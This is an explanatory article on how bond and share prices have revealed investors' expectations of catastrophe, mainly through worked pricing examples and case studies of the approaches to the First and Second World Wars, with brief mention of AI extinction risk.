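# How asset prices have reflected the risk of catastrophe: world wars, nuclear war, pandemics and AI extinction

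## How can an asset price reveal the chance of a catastrophe?

The price of a bond or a share depends on what its buyers expect to happen. Someone who lends to a government for ten years has to consider whether it will still be paying in year nine, and someone who buys shares in a shipping company has to consider whether the sea lanes will stay open. Economists and historians have therefore used old prices to estimate how likely investors at the time thought a war or a default was. Some researchers now believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. A common reply is that investors have money at stake and would have marked prices down if they saw a serious chance of this, yet markets look calm. Judging this reply requires knowing how investors' estimates of a catastrophe's probability affect prices, and how much an outsider can infer about those estimates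 from prices.

### Bonds, shares and efficient markets

A bond is a tradable debt on which a government or company owes the holder fixed payments on fixed dates. Its yield is the annual return it offers at its current price, so the yield rises when the price falls. The SEC, the American securities regulator, gives the example of a $1,000 ten-year bond that pays 3% a year. If new bonds pay 4% a year later, the old one will sell for about $925, and at that price it yields 4% too. If buyers doubt the borrower, they also offer less, and the yield rises. The yield spread is the extra yield of a risky bond over a safer one of similar length.

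The real interest rate on a bond is its yield minus expected inflation. If a bond yields 5% and people expect prices to rise by 3%, the real rate is 2%. *A Primer for Investing in Bonds* describes inflation-protected US Treasury bonds, whose principal moves with consumer prices, so their yield is already a real rate. Real rates are relevant to catastrophe risk because people who doubt that they have a future may save less for it, which leaves fewer lenders.

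A share is a claim on a company's profits, with no promised payment. In basic theory, it is worth the dividends that investors expect from it, with distant dividends counting for less than near ones. A war can lower that value by destroying profits. It can also make investors more nervous, so they value the same expected dividends less and demand a larger risk premium, which is the extra expected return for bearing a risk.

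Reading prices as forecasts relies on the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect the information available to investors. *Trendspotting in asset markets* (2013), written by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences for that year's economics prize, explains the reasoning. If investors could foresee a large rise in a share's price next year, they would buy the share today, pushing up the price until it was no longer a bargain. After that, only news can move the price. In 1969, Eugene Fama, one of the prizewinners, and three colleagues tested this with an event study, which compares how prices move when news arrives with how they normally move. They found that prices reflected news of stock splits very quickly.

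Investors have seen thousands of stock splits, so how they price splits may not show how well they price the risk of a world war. It is also hard to show that any price is wrong, because that requires judging how much compensation for risk would have been reasonable, and economists disagree about that. Robert Shiller, who shared the prize, found that share prices swing far more than later dividends can explain. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences left open how far such swings come from changing attitudes to risk and how far from mispricing.

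### From a price to a probability

Take a bond that promises a single payment of $100 in one year. The safe interest rate is 3%. Investors see a 10% chance that the borrower defaults, in which case they recover 40% of the promised sum, and for the moment they demand no risk premium. The payment they expect is

0.90 × $100 + 0.10 × $40 = $94.

They will pay $94 / 1.03 = $91.26 for it. At that price, the promised $100 represents a yield of 9.6%, a spread of 6.6 percentage points over the safe rate.

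A historian has the price and wants the probability, so she runs the sum backwards. Write P for the price, F for the promised payment, r for the safe rate, R for the fraction recovered and p for the chance of default. Then

P = F × [1 − p(1 − R)] / (1 + r), so p = [1 − P(1 + r)/F] / (1 − R).

With the numbers above, p = (1 − 0.94) / 0.60 = 10%, as it should. But this result depends on the assumed recovery rate of 40%, and nobody knows in advance what a government will pay its creditors after losing a war. The same $91.26 price means a 6% chance of default if holders would recover nothing, and a 20% chance if they would recover 70 cents on the dollar.

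If investors dislike the risk enough to demand an expected return of 5% instead of 3%, they will pay only $94 / 1.05 = $89.52, and the yield rises to 11.7%. They still believe that the chance of default is 10%, but putting that price into the formula with the safe rate gives a chance of 13%. Economists call this inflated figure the risk-neutral probability, since it would be correct only if investors were indifferent to risk.

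Actual gaps can be much wider. *Bond prices, default probabilities and risk premiums*, by Hull, Predescu and White, found that the price of a seven-year A-rated bond implied an average default probability almost ten times the historical one. *Corporate Bond Default Risk*, which covers 150 years, found that yield spreads were on average about twice the losses from default. The two results measure different things, and they probably differ partly because even a small premium is many times the expected loss when defaults are very rare. This makes it hard to infer the probability of catastrophes, which are rarer still. More surprisingly, spreads in the 150-year record were poor predictors of default rates, while share returns and their volatility did better.

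Why do investors demand so much? Mostly because disasters take money away when people can least spare it. A formula in *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), a paper on the risks of suddenly stopping a climate-cooling programme, makes this precise. The priced chance of a disaster equals its true chance multiplied by

(share of consumption left after the disaster)^(−γ),

where γ measures how strongly people dislike risk. With γ = 2, a disaster that halves consumption gets a multiplier of 0.5^(−2) = 4, so investors price a 1% danger as if it were 4%.

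The multiplier also changes over time. In *Forecasting Crashes with a Smile*, Martin and Shi (2025) studied options, contracts that can pay out when a share falls below a set price. Unadjusted probabilities from these contracts overstated the risk of a crash most severely in crises. Martin and Shi's own measure, which corrects for risk aversion by imagining an investor who holds the whole market, forecast crashes in individual shares better. Even with this kind of correction, the estimates are imprecise. In *The Physical Crash Frontier*, Zhuang (2026) used more than a thousand sets of S&P 500 option prices from 2013 to 2023 to find the range of probabilities of a 10% fall within about a month that were compatible with those prices. The highest probability was typically two to three times the lowest, and Zhuang had to assume a cap on how far the index could rise to get a lower limit above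 zero. The range was this wide even though the market is one of the most heavily traded in the world and a 10% fall is much milder than a catastrophe.

If risk premiums inflate the probability implied by asset prices, a low implied probability means the true one should be lower still. Calm markets are therefore reassuring about a danger that investors have thought about and can protect themselves from by trading, but this reasoning is less sound for changes over time. *Beneath the VIX* (2026) gives an identity in which the proportional change in a priced probability combines the change in the true probability with the change in the multiplier, the ratio of the priced probability to the true one. If the true probability doubles from 1% to 2% while the multiplier falls from 3 to 1.5, the priced probability stays at 3%.

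### Why expected disasters move prices so little

When news arrives, the price moves by roughly the change in probability times the loss:

change in price ≈ change in probability × loss if the event happens.

The months before the Iraq war offer an unusually clear example, because an online betting exchange sold a contract that paid $10 if Saddam Hussein was out of power by a given date. A price of $7.50 therefore meant a chance of about 75%. Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2003), in *What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?*, compared this contract with other prices between September 2002 and February 2003. For each 10-percentage-point rise in the chance of his removal, the S&P 500 fell by about 1.5% and oil rose by about a dollar a barrel. Scaled up from 10 points to 100, this implies that war would lower the value of American shares by about 15%. That figure is an average over very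 different possible wars. Option prices suggested a 70% chance of a fall of up to 15% and a 10% chance of a fall of more than 30%.

By the end of their data the chance of war stood at 75%, so the outbreak itself could add only the last quarter of the war's full 15% effect on prices, or less than 4%. Wolfers said in The Harvard Crimson's *Study Finds Heavy Cost of War* that by mid-March investors had already priced in about 95% of the effect. That leaves less than 1% for the day war broke out. Someone who looked only at that day's price change would conclude that investors thought the war mattered little. Leigh and colleagues suspect that even the attack on Pearl Harbor was partly priced in beforehand, since war with Japan and Germany was somewhat foreseeable on 6 December 1941.

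The loss in the formula also depends on what the news means at the time. *Political News and Stock Prices* (2004), which used the same betting contract, found that a higher chance of Saddam's fall lowered share prices before the invasion, because it signalled a costly war. After the fighting began, a higher chance of his fall raised share prices, because it signalled a quick end to the war.

By this rule, a tail risk, the risk of an improbable and very damaging event, can rise by a worrying amount without visibly moving share prices. The economist Scott Sumner made this point on Econlib in August 2017, during the tensions with North Korea. An action that creates a 0.1% chance of nuclear war within a year is horrible, but it should move shares by less than 0.1%, too little to notice among ordinary price changes. Suppose that shares commonly move 1% in a day and that a nuclear war would destroy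 80% of their value. The chance of war would have to jump by 2.5 percentage points in a day to produce even a 2% fall. Shares did drop noticeably that August, but Sumner thought the likelier reason was fear of a political crisis between the United States, Japan and China, well short of nuclear war, so even a noticeable fall does not show which danger caused it.

### What investors can still collect

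All of this assumes that someone will be around afterwards to be paid, which is more likely with some catastrophes than others. Most cause only partial losses. In the American railroad crisis of 1873–1875, according to *Corporate Bond Default Risk*, defaults totaled 36% of the face value of the corporate bond market. That was worse than anything in the Great Depression, yet most bonds did not default. An investor who saw the crisis coming could have done well by selling the weak bonds and holding the strong ones. When investors can profit from foresight in this way, there is good reason to expect prices to reflect it.

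A revolution or a lost war can wipe out one country's market. A Parisian who held Russian bonds in 1917 lost them but kept her other investments. Foreign holders and anyone able to move money abroad therefore had a reason to sell early, and their selling could push the price down. Residents who couldn't move their savings abroad had less to gain from a correct forecast.

Traders usually put a forecast into a price to profit after the event, but a trader who bets correctly on human extinction cannot spend the winnings. Sumner, agreeing with a post by the economist Alex Tabarrok, adds that share prices are relative prices, and if everything is going to be destroyed, it is not obvious why one asset should lose value against another. Extinction risk might still affect prices in advance, for instance through saving or spending. In the model of AI shares in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), it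 partly offsets the premium that investors pay for them.

### How much silence is worth

Market silence is the absence of a visible price response to a risk that some informed people consider serious. Its value as evidence depends on one ratio:

chance of silence if the risk is high / chance of silence if the risk is low.

Multiplying the earlier odds that a risk is high by this ratio gives the updated odds. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that some danger is high, which is odds of 1 to 4. She expects no visible price movement 90% of the time if the danger is low. If it is high, she still expects none 60% of the time, because investors might overlook the danger, be unable to profit from it, or move prices too little to notice. The ratio is 0.60 / 0.90, or two thirds. If she then sees no movement, her odds fall to 1 to 6, a probability of about 14%. If she were confident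 that investors would react to a high danger, and put the chance of no visible movement in that case at 9%, the ratio would be one tenth and her probability would fall to about 2%.

So the argument is nearly all about the numerator. Whatever kept investors from reacting one day is probably still there the next, so it is also a mistake to treat a hundred calm days as independent evidence and multiply the ratio by itself a hundred times.

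History can help with the numerator if we can identify past dangers that were high and see what happened to prices. But it is hard to know which dangers were high. A war that broke out may have had only a 5% chance of happening, in which case investors who ignored it made no great error. A nuclear war may have been a real possibility even though it never happened, and investors who priced it in will look too pessimistic in hindsight (economists call this a peso problem). A fair test therefore needs an estimate of the danger that was made at the time and not derived from the prices being tested.

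The Iraq study compared the betting price with the "Saddameter", the odds of an invasion that William Saletan, a journalist at the online magazine Slate, gave at the end of each of his weekday columns. Saletan told Leigh and colleagues that he worked mainly from the news wires, never looked at the stock or oil markets, and did not know that anyone was betting on the war. His odds and the betting price moved closely together, with a correlation of 0.88. Using his odds to correct for errors in the betting price raised the estimated effect of war on the oil price from $9 a barrel to about $14.

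Few historical dangers had a commentator like Saletan estimating their probability at the time, and even judgements made independently of prices can be biased. *Emotions and Subjective Crash Beliefs* (Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller, 2024) studied two decades of surveys in which investors estimated the chance of a catastrophic stock market crash. Their estimates were far above the historical frequency of such crashes, and the part that fundamentals could not explain was associated with strongly negative emotion in what the respondents wrote. Diaries and opinion polls from 1914 or 1962 may have the same bias. If they do, a historian who takes them at face value will judge markets complacent too often.

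## Did investors see the First World War coming?

In 1914 London was the world's largest capital market, and the bonds of the other great powers made up about half of the foreign government debt quoted there, so its investors had more reason than most people to watch for a European war. Yet the prices they paid show almost no sign of alarm until the last week of July, days before the great powers began to fight. It is harder to say whether these investors were poor forecasters, because that depends on how likely the war was.

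### Calmer bonds after 1880

The historian Niall Ferguson (2006), in *Political risk and the international bond market*, used bond prices and the financial press to measure how political events affected London investors. He found that these events affected bond prices much less between 1881 and 1914 than between 1843 and 1880. Ferguson (2008), in *Earning from History?*, writes that Austrian, French, German and Russian bonds often swung violently on political news before 1880. Afterwards their yields drifted down, and the crises over Morocco and the Balkans in the decade before the war caused "scarcely a tremor". By 1913, only the Greek and Nicaraguan governments had London bonds that yielded over two percentage points more than consols, the British government's perpetual bonds.

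*Financial Globalization and Emerging Market Bond Prices* finds that improvements in weaker borrowers' own condition explain an important part of the fall in their spreads before the war, but leave another important part unexplained. Narrow spreads are therefore not proof that investors were complacent. Investors no longer seemed to worry much about quarrels among the great powers, but they still cared about violence in general. *Bloodshed or Reforms*, which covers emerging-market bonds from 1870 to 1913, links wars and political violence to higher borrowing costs.

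Calm prices could mean that investors thought a great war was unlikely, or that they thought it would do little damage. There is decent evidence against the second explanation. In 1885 the Economist predicted that war would bring heavy government borrowing, a drain of gold from the Bank of England and the probable bankruptcy of Russia (quoted in Ferguson 2005, *Political Risk and the International Bond Market*, an earlier version of the 2006 article). In 1899 the Warsaw financier Ivan Bloch estimated that war would immediately cut securities prices by 25% to 50%.

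With losses of that size, a rise of 4 percentage points in the chance of war should lower bond prices by 1% to 2%, which is easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations. A rise of 20 points should lower them by 5% to 10%, which would be hard to miss. The quiet London market during the Moroccan crises is therefore good evidence that investors did not suddenly think war probable, though they may have thought it slightly more likely than before.

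Some contemporaries thought a great war was unlikely because it would be ruinous. Bloch thought that such a war would bankrupt nations and therefore had no future. The journalist Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that financial interdependence had made war between the great powers an economic impossibility. Anyone who accepted this reasoning would have thought war less likely as the potential losses grew, so bond prices might not have reacted as weapons became more destructive.

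### June and July 1914

A Bosnian Serb assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, on 28 June. The weekly yields below come from Ferguson, who took them from The Economist. A consol paid £2.50 a year for ever on each £100 of face value, so the prices in the second column are £2.50 divided by the yield.

| Date | Consol yield | Consol price | France | Russia | Austria | Germany |
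|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | 3.33% | £75.08 | 3.59% | 4.13% | 4.71% | 3.90% |
| 3 July | 3.31% | £75.53 | 3.58% | 4.13% | 4.65% | 3.90% |
| 10 July | 3.30% | £75.76 | 3.62% | 4.13% | 4.65% | 3.92% |
| 17 July | 3.29% | £75.99 | 3.62% | 4.13% | 4.94% | 3.92% |
| 24 July | 3.33% | £75.08 | 3.69% | 4.13% | 5.00% | 3.95% |
| 31 July | 3.55% | £70.42 | 3.64% | 4.24% | 5.13% | 4.11% |

The assassination did not push interest rates up. By 3 July the yields on consols and Austrian bonds had fallen slightly, and the rate on first-class commercial bills, the short-term debts that financed trade, had dropped from about 2.4% to 1.9%. The price of consols kept rising until 17 July, then fell 1.2% in the following week and 6.2% in the week to 31 July. That last fall raised the yield only from 3.33% to 3.55%, but it took £4.66, or nearly two years' interest, off the price of a bond that paid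 £2.50 a year.

Austrian bonds fell earlier. Their yield jumped between 10 and 17 July, so some holders were evidently worried by then. The first English-language suggestion Ferguson could find that the crisis might have financial consequences appeared in The Times on 22 July, and Austria-Hungary sent Serbia its ultimatum the next day. If we treat these bonds as perpetual too, their price fell by 7% in the two weeks to 24 July. But they had yielded 4.82% in mid-June, before the archduke was assassinated, so part of the rise in yield was within their normal range. German and Russian yields hardly moved in those two weeks, so investors seem to have feared a war between Austria and Serbia, with little thought of a general one.

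Price moves in the last week are hard to interpret. German bonds fell about 4%, and Russian and Austrian bonds about 2.5% each. Consols fell by more than any of these, although Britain was the safest borrower of the four and had not yet decided to fight. Investors were rushing to raise cash, and they probably sold consols because they could still find buyers for them. Some of the foreign prices may also be stale, since the continental exchanges were closing that week. The French yield even fell.

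Consols fell 7.3% between 17 and 31 July. If investors expected war to lower consol prices by Bloch's 25% to 50%, that fall implies the chance of war rose by 15 to 29 percentage points. Such a rise seems far too small, because by 31 July Austria was already fighting Serbia and Russia had begun general mobilization. But if investors expected war to lower British bond prices by only 10%, the implied rise is 73 points, and they look well informed.

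### Five months with few prices

Vienna closed its stock exchange on 27 July, and by 30 July every exchange on the Continent had shut. London and New York followed on 31 July. The London exchange reopened on 4 January 1915, after the first such closure since it was founded in 1773. New York allowed cash trading in bonds from 28 November 1914, but unrestricted trading returned only on 1 April 1915.

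Ferguson describes how the crisis spread through London. The jobbers, dealers who financed their shareholdings with borrowed money, were hit first. Orders to sell drove the value of their shares below their debts, and several went bankrupt. Brokers who dealt in commercial bills were waiting for money from continental clients who could no longer send it. The merchant banks that had guaranteed those bills would have to pay instead. The large commercial banks, which lent to the bill market from day to day, responded by calling in their loans, which forced more selling. Europeans also sold American securities and brought the money home, so the pound rose from $4.88 on 23 July to $6.25 on 4 August.

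When an exchange closes, the price record has a gap on the days when sellers would have accepted the lowest prices. Suppose a share would have fallen from 100 to 60 in August and recovered to 90 by January. A chart that joins the last July price to the first January price would show only a 10% decline. When trading stopped, London shares were down only 7% on the year, but Ferguson thinks prices would probably have collapsed as far as in 1929, or further, if markets had stayed open.

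People kept trading in the street, and Ferguson used scattered prices from The Times to estimate losses by the end of 1914. Russian government bonds had fallen 8.8%, consols 9.3%, French bonds 13.2% and Austrian bonds 23%. These figures leave out sellers who couldn't find a buyer. They also come after a huge rescue, in which the British government postponed the payment of most debts, issued emergency banknotes and promised to cover the Bank of England's losses on bills accepted before the war.

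The larger losses came later. By 1920, British government bonds had lost 46% after inflation, even counting interest, and British shares had lost 27%. Holders of Russian bonds fared far worse after the Bolsheviks defaulted in 1918. Britain's losses were fairly typical of wartime. *Are Government Bonds Safe in Times of War and Pandemic?* (Jiang, Lustig and colleagues, 2026) examines three centuries of British and American government debt. Over four years of war, bond returns lagged economic growth by a cumulative 31% because of unexpected inflation and financial repression, meaning policies that push savings into government debt at low rates. Columbia Business School's summary of the research puts inflation at about 20% over the first four years of war. So even an investor in 1914 who was certain that Britain would never default could have had good reason to sell consols at the prospect of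 war.

A British investor who foresaw the war could also have moved his money abroad. If he had put everything into leading American shares on the eve of the war, he would have seen the index of real returns rise by an average of 47% between 1914 and 1923. Ferguson finds little evidence that many Londoners did this, and no sign that investors bought strategic commodities before the war. Since foreseeing this war could have been profitable, investors' calm can't be explained by a belief that nobody would survive to collect the gains.

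### Money, memory and false alarms

Ferguson's 2008 paper attributes some of the calm to abundant liquidity. Gold production had risen, banks were lending more against their reserves, and savings banks were attracting deposits from people who had never invested before. More money invested in the same bonds would narrow spreads. But it should also have lowered the yield on consols, the safest bonds, yet that yield rose by more than a percentage point between 1897 and 1914. Abundant liquidity is also a poor explanation of why spreads failed to widen when the news got worse.

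In the 2006 article, Ferguson considered the spread of the gold standard, closer financial integration and changes in government finances as explanations, but he preferred a fourth, the growing separation of national bond markets. If Germans held most German bonds, few people in London presumably had any to sell when relations with Germany soured. He conceded that even this cannot explain why investors in London were so slow to see the risk in 1914.

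The economist Barry Eichengreen offered three other explanations in a comment published with Ferguson's 2008 paper. He was writing about the calm of American markets after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which Ferguson had compared to the calm before 1914, but his explanations could also apply to 1914. Investors may judge correctly that a catastrophe is improbable. They may have disaster myopia, a tendency to underestimate the risk of rare disasters. Or they may see the danger clearly, but other forces, such as low interest rates, outweigh its effect on prices.

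Other influences on consol yields could have hidden a slow rise in war risk over twenty years. This explanation is less convincing for July 1914, when Ferguson's weekly figures show no large opposing movement that could have concealed a war scare.

Disaster myopia is the tendency to give less weight to the risk of a disaster the longer ago the last one was. Jack Guttentag and Richard Herring developed the idea in 1985 to explain lending by international banks. Competition pushes even cautious banks to behave this way, because a bank that charges extra for a remote danger loses customers to banks that don't. The tendency is stronger where information about the danger is scarce, where managers invest other people's money, and where lenders expect the government to rescue them.

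Ferguson suggests that a world war stops affecting investors' behaviour after about twenty-five years. This seems to fit 1914, when almost a century had passed since the last general European war. It fits less well with the start of his calmer period in 1881, only ten years after the Franco-Prussian War, which many bankers must have remembered. Most of the calming may have come later, but he compares averages over several decades, and that comparison alone cannot show when it happened.

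Investors could also have learned from false alarms, which is more reasonable than forgetting. Suppose they had seen five great-power crises end peacefully and had no other information. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, puts the chance that the next crisis ends in war at (0 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 14%. With that chance and Bloch's losses, bond prices should have fallen by roughly 4% to 7% when investors recognized July 1914 as another such crisis, less whatever risk of war was already in the price. By 24 July consols had fallen by 1.2%. False alarms can therefore explain a muted reaction, but they can explain one this small only if investors remembered many more than five, or thought the Serbian affair was a smaller crisis than the earlier ones.

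### Shares in Brussels

If investors had stopped paying attention to war news, share prices should not have responded to it either. In *Is bad news ever good for stocks?*, Gertjan Verdickt tested this on the Brussels Stock Exchange, then one of the largest in the world, from January 1885 to December 1913. He searched 79,568 articles in The Economist and built two monthly indices. One counted articles about possible wars, identified by words such as "fear" and "tension", and the other counted articles about the outbreak of wars. He read the articles the search found and discarded those only about a war's aftermath. He then compared the indices with the returns on Brussels-listed shares from seven countries, including France, Germany and Russia.

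A tenfold increase in coverage, which is one unit of his indices, went with a fall in share prices of about 3% for threats of war and 9% for outbreaks. A typical swing was closer to a doubling of coverage, which implies a fall of about 0.8% for threats and 3% for outbreaks. The estimates are rather imprecise, with t-statistics just under 2, the usual threshold for significance. Shares of companies outside Europe showed no significant reaction, as one would expect if investors were thinking about where the fighting might spread.

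Share prices tended to recover after a threat of war but kept falling for up to a year after an outbreak. A summary of *Is bad news ever good for stocks?* (Verdickt, 2019) concludes that investors priced war risk appropriately. That seems fair for threats, most of which did not lead to war. It is less convincing for outbreaks, because if prices had absorbed the news at once, a reader of The Economist could not have predicted further falls. The published version, *The Effect of War Risk on Managerial and Investor Behavior* (Verdickt, 2020), adds that company managers responded to war risk by cutting dividends and postponing share issues.

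This evidence qualifies Ferguson's account more than it contradicts it, since shares could fall by 0.8% when war coverage doubled while bonds hardly moved. Investors in Brussels seem to have noticed threats of war, marked prices down a little and then marked them back up. Verdickt's data stop in December 1913, so they cannot show whether the same investors judged the threat any better in July 1914.

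### How likely was the war?

Ferguson argues that the war was not highly probable beforehand, because otherwise more contemporaries would have expected it. It looks almost inevitable now because historians know the outcome and have spent ninety years collecting causes. This is a useful warning about hindsight, but if we conclude that the war was improbable because well-informed investors did not expect it, we cannot also use their expectations as evidence that they judged its probability well.

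Ferguson thinks investors could not attach a probability to the war. He relies on John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1937 that for such matters as the prospect of a European war "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". According to Keynes, people then assume that the present will continue, trust existing prices and copy everyone else. If so, prices should stay flat as danger grows and fall suddenly when the shared assumption fails. Consols behaved much like this in July 1914, but Austrian bonds and Brussels shares responded gradually, and Ferguson himself finds that investors reacted early to the danger of war in the 1930s.

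Evidence from a larger set of wars suggests that investors' surprise in 1914 was typical. In *Market anticipations of conflict onsets*, Thomas Chadefaux (2017) used government bond yields to estimate how contemporaries perceived the risk of every war between or within states from 1816 to 2007. He found that investors tended to underestimate the risk before a war began and to react with surprise immediately afterwards, and that they did not improve over those two centuries.

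But even investors who judge the odds of war correctly will seem to have underestimated them in a study of only the wars that broke out. Imagine ten crises, each with a 20% chance of a war that would take 10 points off a bond priced at 100. Investors who know this price the bond at 98 in every crisis. Two crises end in war, and the bond falls by another 8 points each time. Eight end peacefully, and it regains 2 points each time. The gains and losses cancel out, so the investors made no error on average, but a historian who looks only at the two wars will conclude that they underestimated the danger both times. Kapstein, Rexer and Rivera-Triviño (2023) accordingly argue in *Pricing Conflict Risk* that price swings after violence don't show that investors had mispriced the risk.

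William Nordhaus raised the same problem when economists discussed Ferguson's paper, and suggested studying wars of every size along with border incidents and rumours of war. Verdickt's index of threats comes close to this because it includes scares that passed. Chadefaux notes that forecasts of war may also be self-defeating, since a government that sees alarm in the bond market may draw back. The wars that do break out will then tend to be the ones investors missed, making investors seem worse at judging the risk than they were.

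Studying only wars also leaves out false alarms. Hélène Rey, another commentator on Ferguson's paper, noted that many of his warning signs were present in the spring of 2008. Over five years, copper futures had risen by 413%, wheat by 314% and oil by 200%, but she saw no marked worsening of international relations. Growth in China and India was a more likely cause. She thought asset prices had been very noisy predictors of war at best, and that Ferguson's four cases (the two world wars, Korea and Cuba) were too few to support a general rule.

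To show that investors ignored a decade of mounting danger, one would therefore need to know how likely war was, and nobody has measured that independently of investors' own behaviour. It would be easier to test whether they reacted too slowly after the ultimatum to Serbia. The Economist dated Europe's sudden fear of a great war to Sunday 26 July, which falls between two of Ferguson's weekly readings, so his figures cannot show whether investors were one day late or five. Edward Glaeser asked in the same discussion for detailed prices from 25 June to 1 August, to see whether investors had responded to each step towards war before the exchanges closed.

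## What did government bonds reveal about the approach of the Second World War?

The First World War took London's investors by surprise, but Ferguson thinks they had "priced in" a second world war at least a year before it began in September 1939, and perhaps as much as three years before. Bond prices from London, Zurich and Stockholm support the one-year estimate much better than the three-year one. They also fell sharply when the fighting started, so even investors who saw the war coming had been far from sure of it.

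### London from 1933 to 1939

Investors who remembered the First World War and expected another should have sold continental bonds and bought gold and dollars, which had held their value. Ferguson looked for signs that they did.

German bonds began to fall in London almost as soon as Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, according to Brown and Burdekin (2002). Their paper, *German Debt Traded in London During the Second World War*, follows two German loans, from 1924 and 1930, that continued to trade in London throughout the war. French bonds began to fall in 1935, before German troops entered the demilitarized Rhineland in March 1936. Polish bonds became more volatile from the spring of 1936, and Czechoslovak bonds from the spring of 1938.

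More signs of approaching war appeared in 1938. The pound slipped against the dollar from February 1938 until March 1939, the London gold price rose by 8% between February and December 1938, and the Bank of England was losing gold and dollars more than a year and a half before the war. In September 1938, Britain and France agreed at Munich to let Germany take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia. Prices rose, but this was mostly a recovery from the previous week's panic, and they then continued to fall. The Economist wrote on 1 October that few people in the City could have failed to see "the strong possibility of an armed conflict".

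Some of them did fail to see the war coming. Montagu Norman, the governor of the Bank of England, called war "as remote as the Millennium" in April 1935, and in January 1939 he still did not expect it that year. Ferguson gives more weight to what investors did with their money, which seems right, but not all the capital flows support him. Net foreign assets in the United States fell by just over $600 million between 1936 and 1938 and jumped only in 1939 and 1940. If Europeans had been moving their savings to safety on a large scale from 1936, that figure should have risen earlier.

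The three-year estimate depends on the evidence from before 1938, and most of it has other explanations. Shares in Vickers, Britain's biggest arms maker, rose fivefold between 1933 and 1936, but Vickers stood to profit from rearmament even if rearmament prevented a war. German bonds were already a doubtful investment before Hitler took office. Billings describes in *Managing Risk or Appeasing the Nazis?* how a financial crisis led Germany to suspend payment on its international debts in July 1931, after which creditors had to accept limited payments under an agreement that they renewed until the war. The Nazis also wanted to make Germany self-sufficient, so a bondholder in 1933 had good reasons to sell even without considering war.

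### Why neutral exchanges kept a better record

Governments at war need to borrow cheaply, and the belligerents of 1939 heavily controlled their stock exchanges or closed them. Neutral Switzerland did not control prices or transactions, and it let foreigners trade freely. Its exchange closed only from 10 May to 8 July 1940, when it was unclear whether the German army would attack France through Belgium or through Switzerland. *History as Reflected in Capital Markets* (Frey and Kucher, 2000) uses the monthly prices of bonds that the governments of Germany, Austria, France, Belgium and Switzerland had sold in Switzerland. The data run from December 1933 (December 1928 for Swiss bonds) to December 1948.

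Defeat, occupation or bankruptcy could stop payment on these bonds, so fear of any of them lowered the price. The bonds paid in Swiss francs, so inflation in Germany or France could not shrink what the holder was owed. A fall in the price of one country's bonds relative to the others therefore mostly reflected fear of default. Investors also had a reason not to let their politics guide their trading, since even a Nazi sympathizer would lose money if he held German bonds out of loyalty and Germany then defaulted.

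But bondholders care about a war only insofar as it affects payment. German bonds did not react when Germany surrendered in May 1945, which Frey and Kucher, in *Wars and Markets*, call the most prominent example of a historic event that bond prices did not reflect. The bonds had already fallen 34% in February, when the Allied leaders at Yalta agreed to demand unconditional surrender and to divide Germany into occupation zones.

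### How to date a turning point

Anyone comparing a chart of prices with a chronology of the 1930s can easily find a fall where they expect one. A test for structural breaks, which are lasting shifts in the level of a series, picks the dates of those shifts from the prices alone.

If a bond's prices over eight months are 60, 61, 59, 60, 50, 51, 49 and 50, their average is 55, and the squared distances from it add up to 204. Using one average for the first four months and another for the last four reduces the total to 4, while splitting the series after the third month reduces it only to 84. The best date for the break is therefore between the fourth and fifth months. To check whether the improvement is too large to be luck, statisticians use the F-statistic, which is larger the more the split reduces the total.

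Real bond prices are harder to work with, because each month's price starts from the last one and because interest rates move all bonds together. Frey and Kucher dealt with this in four steps:

1. They took the first 36 months of a country's prices and fitted an equation that predicts the price from its own past and from an index of all government bonds in Zurich. They then tested for a shift in the middle of this window.
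2. They moved the window forward by a month and repeated the test, until they reached the end of the data.
3. They picked the windows in which the evidence for a shift was strongest.
4. Within each of these windows they tried every possible date for the shift and kept the one with the highest F-statistic.

The equation in the last step is

log price = a + b × log of last month's price + c × log of the bond index + γ × D,

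where D is 0 before the candidate date and 1 from then on, so γ is the size of the shift. To find out how large an F-statistic could arise by luck, they simulated 5,000 series that contained no break. Only 5% of the results exceeded 4.32.

Because the bond index is in the equation, γ measures how far a country's bonds moved relative to the rest. An event that hit all bonds equally would not show up in γ, so Frey and Kucher also ran the test on the index itself. The test detects only jumps, which is a more serious limitation for judging whether investors foresaw the war. If investors had grown steadily more worried from 1936 to 1939, prices would have slid without a clear break, so a year without breaks is weak evidence that investors were calm.

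### Zurich

The table gives the breaks up to the outbreak of war, with the events to which Frey and Kucher link them.

| Date of break | Event | Germany | Austria | France | Belgium | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1933 | Nazi dictatorship | no data | no data | no data | no data | −4% |
| March 1935 | German conscription | | | | | −6% |
| May 1936 | Germany occupies the Rhineland | | | −4% | | |
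| July–September 1936 | Berlin Olympics | +8% | | | | +7% |
| September 1937 | None identified | | | | −3% | |
| March 1938 | Germany annexes Austria | | −46% | | | |
| March 1939 | Germany invades Czechoslovakia | −17% | | | | |
| August–October 1939 | Germany invades Poland | −39% | −46% | −25% | −10% | +3% |

In March 1939, Hitler took territory that he could not claim was German. Bondholders evidently concluded that he would not stop there, and German bonds lost 17% relative to the market. This fall, six months before the war, is the best evidence of foresight in the table. But when the war came, the same bonds lost another 39%, and the index of all government bonds in Zurich fell by 26%. Prices should have moved very little at the outbreak if investors had been certain of war in August.

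In September 1939, investors sold both German and French bonds rather than favouring either side. They also sold the bonds of Belgium, which was still neutral, and bought Swiss ones. Waldenström and Frey, in *How Government Bond Prices Reflect Wartime Events*, likewise find that the outbreak of war sharply lowered the prices of government bonds in Stockholm, another market that stayed free of controls.

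Bond prices in Zurich offer little support for the idea that investors began pricing in the war in 1936. Austrian and Belgian bonds rose strongly until 1937, and German bonds partly recovered in 1937 and 1938 before falling again from the middle of 1938. French bonds were fairly stable in Zurich until mid-1938, although in London they had been falling since 1935. The difference may be due to currencies. France devalued the franc in 1936, which would have hurt investors in London whose French bonds paid in francs, but not those in Zurich. If so, much of the fall in London had little to do with fear of war.

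German annexation brought Austrian bonds under Germany's strict controls on foreign payments, which could explain much of their 46% fall even if nobody expected a wider war.

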